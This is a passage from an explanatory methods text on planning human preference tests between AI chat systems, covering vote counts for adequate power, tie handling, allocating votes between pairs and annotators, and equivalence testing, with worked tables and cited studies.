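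Leaving out one annotator or one type of prompt at a time is usually more informative. In the short-story study, leaving out the student who most favoured the reasoning systems lowers those systems' share of the overall votes from 55.2% to 51.1%.

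## How many votes are needed, and what an inconclusive result shows

A test with too few votes will often miss a real difference, and readers may then take the result as evidence that the two systems are equally good. Once researchers decide how large a difference they want to detect, they can calculate the test's power, its chance of detecting a difference of that size, before recruiting anyone.

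### The basic rule

Near an even split, the standard error of a win rate from *n* independent decisive votes is about 0.5/√*n*. The result is significant at the 0.05 level if the observed margin is more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true margin were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 90% power, the true margin has to be another 1.28 standard errors above the threshold, because only 10% of results fall more than 1.28 standard errors below their average. This gives:

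margin = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√*n*

Solving for *n* gives the rule that Lee recommends:

*n* = 2.63 / margin²

The last column of the table divides the result by 0.8 to allow for ties.

| True win rate without ties | Margin | Decisive votes needed | Total votes if a fifth are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 83 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 329 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | 914 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 | 8,219 |

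Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. At the earlier plan's price of 80 cents per vote, detecting a 60% win rate would cost about $260 in wages, and detecting a 52% win rate about $6,600.

The margin in the rule is the winner's share of votes minus 50%, which is easy to confuse with the difference between the two win rates. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) planned a forced-choice test with 80% power, for which the constant is 1.96 instead of 2.63. They calculated that they needed 196 votes to detect a 10-point difference between two systems' win rates. That difference is a 55–45 split, so the margin is 5 points and the test needs about 785 votes. The figure of 196 is correct for a 10-point margin, which is a 60–40 split.

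Their general approach is still good. They chose the smallest difference they cared about and fixed the sample size before running most of the experiments. They contrast this with the BlenderBot study by Smith and colleagues, who kept collecting dialogues until the results were significant.

### How often the differences are small

Lee applied the rule to 34 pairings of systems on Chatbot Arena that each had at least 200 decisive votes. The median margin was 0.32, which takes 26 votes to detect. But six pairings (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, and their median margin of 0.072 takes about 506 votes to detect.

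The 17.6% figure is rough because it rests on only six such pairings, and the true share in similar data could easily be 10% or 25%. It may also be too low for most researchers' purposes. A team comparing two versions of its own system will usually face a smaller difference than in the typical Arena pairing, which might match a leading system with a much weaker one. In BigCodeArena, where people could run the systems' code before voting, 27 of 66 pairings had margins of 0.10 or less, but some of those pairings had as few as ten decisive votes, so their margins are very uncertain.

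Lee also argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect. For the same pairs of systems, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-bench. However, Arena has only one vote per prompt, so its figure mixes variation between prompts with variation between voters, which weakens the comparison. The margins don't clearly support the argument either. The median margin was 0.285 on MT-bench, slightly lower than on Arena, and three of the 15 MT-bench pairings had margins at or below 0.10. A narrow set of prompts could plausibly still give more consistent results, but they would apply only to that kind of prompt.

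### Spending votes on the most informative prompts

Lee tested a two-stage method for concentrating votes on the types of prompt that best show a difference between the systems. It collects a few votes on each type, then collects the rest only on the types with the largest margins. According to Lee's mathematical analysis, this helps only if a few types account for most of the difference. If the difference is spread evenly, no allocation does substantially better than giving each type votes in proportion to its share of the prompts.

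Lee then replayed existing votes to see what the method would have achieved. On Arena it didn't increase power on average and sometimes reduced it. On MT-bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is barely above the 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference between two equal systems.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, proposed choosing individual pairs of responses instead of types of prompt. Their method uses the probabilities that each system assigned to its own words to measure how different two responses are, then shows annotators the most dissimilar pairs first. In a comparison of two sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google system, the most dissimilar fifth of pairs had 54% fewer ties than a random selection.

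That was the best of four comparisons. The same measure reduced ties by 22% for two sizes of another system, Dolly, and slightly increased them when Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly. Even a 54% reduction in ties reduces the votes needed by only about a quarter if 40% of votes would normally be ties. To get 263 decisive votes, a researcher would need 322 votes instead of 438.

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, found a similar reduction for machine translation. They used methods such as choosing texts that the systems had translated differently, and needed about 70% as many human judgements to rank the systems as reliably as with randomly chosen texts.

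The main problem with all of these methods is that they change what the test measures. Suppose A wins 70% of votes on coding prompts, which make up a fifth of the total, and 50% on everything else. Its overall win rate is 54%, which takes 1,644 votes to detect. With only coding prompts, 66 votes are enough, but they show only that people prefer A for coding. They would be just as favourable if A were slightly worse on everything else. Choosing dissimilar responses also makes ties rarer than they would be in ordinary use.

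Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method may over-represent pronounced differences. They intend it for deciding which pairs to annotate first, not which to exclude, but if the money runs out early, the remaining pairs are excluded anyway. A researcher who wants an overall win rate can still oversample informative prompts by drawing some from every type and weighting the results by each type's normal share. Selecting prompts this way is much less of a problem in a test that asks only whether a new version differs from the old one anywhere.

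### What a pilot can tell you

Lee suggests estimating the margin for the planning rule from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. In Lee's example, a system wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies a full test of 731 votes. The standard error of that 56% is 7 percentage points. The full test needs only 156 votes if the true win rate is one standard error higher, at 63%, but 26,300 if it is one standard error lower, at 49%, which would put the other system slightly ahead.

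A pilot can distinguish a large difference from a small one. Among Arena pairings with at least 200 votes, the ranking by margin after the first 50 votes nearly matched the ranking by final margin (a rank correlation of 0.93). The correlation is this high partly because the pairings ranged from near-ties to very lopsided results, so a researcher whose pilot ends at 56% can't assume that margin is similarly reliable. Researchers who continue only when a pilot looks promising will also tend to overestimate the margin and collect too few votes.

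It is usually better to base the margin on the decision than on the pilot's result. A company that would switch systems only for a win rate of at least 60% needs 263 independent decisive votes. The pilot is more useful for estimating the tie rate, the time per pair and how much annotators differ.

### More pairs or more annotators

The planning rule assumes independent votes. When the same people judge many pairs, the variance of the win rate has three parts, as in the mixed-effects model:

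variance = pair variance/P + annotator variance/A + residual/(P × A)

P is the number of pairs, A is the number of annotators, and every annotator judges every pair. The residual covers everything else that affects a single vote, including chance. It is at most 0.25, and the examples below use that value.

In an invented test, seven annotators judge 60 pairs. Individual annotators' long-run win rates for system A have a standard deviation of 12 points, and those of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance is:

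0.10²/60 + 0.12²/7 + 0.25/420 = 0.0002 + 0.0021 + 0.0006 = 0.0028 (after rounding)

The standard error is the square root of this, about 5.3 points. The researcher could spend more money, or the same money differently:

| Pairs | Annotators | Votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 420 | 5.3 points |
| 120 | 7 | 840 | 4.9 points |
| 60 | 14 | 840 | 3.9 points |
| 30 | 14 | 420 | 4.4 points |

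Doubling the annotators helps much more than doubling the pairs. Even halving the pairs in order to double the annotators is an improvement, although 30 prompts may be too few to represent what users ask. With seven annotators, the standard error couldn't fall below 4.5 points however many pairs they judged, so the test couldn't reach 90% power for a win rate below about 65%.

Annotators don't all have to judge the same pairs. If each judges a random selection, the last term becomes the residual divided by the total number of votes. With the same spreads, the earlier plan of 15 people casting 60 votes each on 300 pairs would have a standard error of 3.6 points. If 60 people cast 15 votes each on the same pairs, the standard error would fall to 2.3 points. Both plans use 900 votes, so the only extra work is recruiting, training and checking more people.

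When pairs differ more than annotators do, the advice reverses, and adding pairs helps more than adding annotators. This can happen if responses occasionally contain serious errors and trained annotators nearly always spot them. With a spread of 5 points between annotators and 25 between pairs, the standard error for 60 pairs and seven annotators is 4.5 points. Doubling the pairs lowers it to 3.4 points, while doubling the annotators lowers it only to 3.9.

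Published advice seems to conflict on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, 2024) simulated translation tests using nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. For a fixed budget, rankings were more stable with one rating each on many documents than with two ratings each on half as many. But Korn and Welty (*Building better AI benchmarks*, 2026) say that researchers often need more than ten people per item. They base this on simulations by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (*Forest vs Tree*, 2025), who compared ways of dividing a budget using datasets in which several people had labelled the same comments or conversations.

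The studies measured different things. Pandita and colleagues tested how well a system's labels match people's labels, for example on whether a comment is toxic. Finding out whether 60% or 90% of people consider a comment toxic requires asking many people about it. When the researchers compared only the majority label, adding items generally helped more than adding people. A win rate averages all votes and doesn't require a precise result for each pair, so one to three votes per pair is usually enough. Riley and colleagues also say that the best choice depends on whether items or annotators vary more.

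Much of this research treated the ratings on each item as if they came from new people, which can make the planned number of ratings far too small. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulations while tracking who gave each rating. On a set of comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

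### When the test finds no difference

In the 2021 test, CEM beat MIME on informativeness by 146 votes to 135. The difference was not significant, but this doesn't show that the two systems were equally informative. Corrected for votes on the same pair, the standard error of CEM's win rate is about 4.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 60%. The votes are consistent with a clear preference for CEM, a smaller preference for MIME or no preference.

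A report of a result like this should give the interval and the smallest difference that the test could reliably have detected. For 90% power, that is 3.24 standard errors, or about 14 points here. So the test would probably have detected a win rate of 64% or more but could easily have missed one of 56%. This calculation should use the standard error, not the observed win rate. Power calculated from the observed win rate only restates the p-value, so a result that wasn't significant will always appear to have had low power.

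### Showing that two systems are equivalent

To show that two systems are about equally good, the researcher has to start by assuming that the difference between them is large, then look for evidence that it is small. This is called an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, one to rule out a larger difference in A's favour and one to rule out a larger difference in B's. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

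Suppose a company decides beforehand that a win rate between 45% and 55% would make no difference to its choice. Here are four possible results, with ties left out and independent votes:

| Votes | A's win rate | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 51% | 46.3–55.7% | Neither a difference nor equivalence shown |
| 1,200 | 51% | 48.6–53.4% | Equivalent |
| 1,200 | 57% | 54.6–59.4% | A is preferred, equivalence not shown |
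| 5,000 | 52% | 50.8–53.2% | A is preferred, but by too little to matter |

The first two rows have the same win rate, but only the larger test can show equivalence. As the last row shows, a difference can be real and still be too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four systems did significantly better in one language than in the other, but all four differences were less than 5 points, within the benchmark's equivalence margin of 10.

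An equivalence test with 90% power needs about 2.71/margin² decisive votes if the systems are equal. For a 5-point margin, that is 1,082 votes, almost the same as the 1,052 needed to detect a 5-point lead. If A's true win rate is 52%, the test needs about 2,380 votes because the rate is closer to the 55% limit. A company that only wants to check that a cheaper system is not more than 5 points worse can test just the lower limit, which takes 857 votes if the systems are equal.

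These figures also assume independent votes. With the seven annotators in the invented example, the 90% interval would extend at least 7.5 points on either side of the win rate however many pairs they judged, so the test could not show equivalence within 5 points.

The equivalence margin can decide the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, just inside the margin of 0.25. With a margin of 0.2, the test would not have shown equivalence. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was less than the usual disagreement between annotators, and also reported results for 5 and 7 points. Reporting several margins is useful, but the amount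 of disagreement between annotators doesn't show how much readers care about a difference. In a preference test, the margin should depend on the decision being made, such as how large a lead would justify switching systems.

Claims of equivalence often don't state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Singh's formula for the number of test questions needed is meant to give 80% power, but it gives only about 60% when the two versions are equally good, because it accounts for the chance of failing one of the two one-sided tests but not the other. Reaching 80% in that case takes about 39% more questions than the formula gives.

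Researchers who didn't set an equivalence margin beforehand can still report which differences their data rule out, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does. In the first row of the table, the votes rule out a preference for A of more than about 6 points. This is useful, but calling the systems equivalent within 6 points would mean choosing the margin to fit the data.

Two systems with equivalent win rates may still suit different people or different prompts. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths questions. Their average scores were 0.6 points apart, but on about 18% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong.

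### Why many ties don't show equivalence

A high tie rate can make two systems look equivalent even when one is clearly better on the prompts that separate them. Both tests in this table had 1,000 independent votes, 900 of them ties:

| Wins for A | Wins for B | Net preference, 90% interval | A's win rate without ties, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 4.4 to 7.6 points | 73–87% |
| 50 | 50 | −1.6 to 1.6 points | 42–58% |

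In the top row, people with a preference chose A four times as often as B. If the company had set an equivalence margin of 10 points for net preference, the systems would still count as equivalent, because the ties keep net preference small. Treating them as equivalent might be acceptable for a chatbot that recommends films, but it would be a mistake for a medical chatbot if most of the 100 decisive votes were about wrong doses.

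In the bottom row, the average preference across all votes is close to zero, but 100 decisive votes are too few to show that people with a preference are evenly split. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance whether the equivalence margin applies to net preference or to the win rate without ties. If the 900 ties came from annotators who weren't reading carefully, even the narrow interval for net preference would provide little information about the systems. Including pairs with a planted error would help the researcher check for this.
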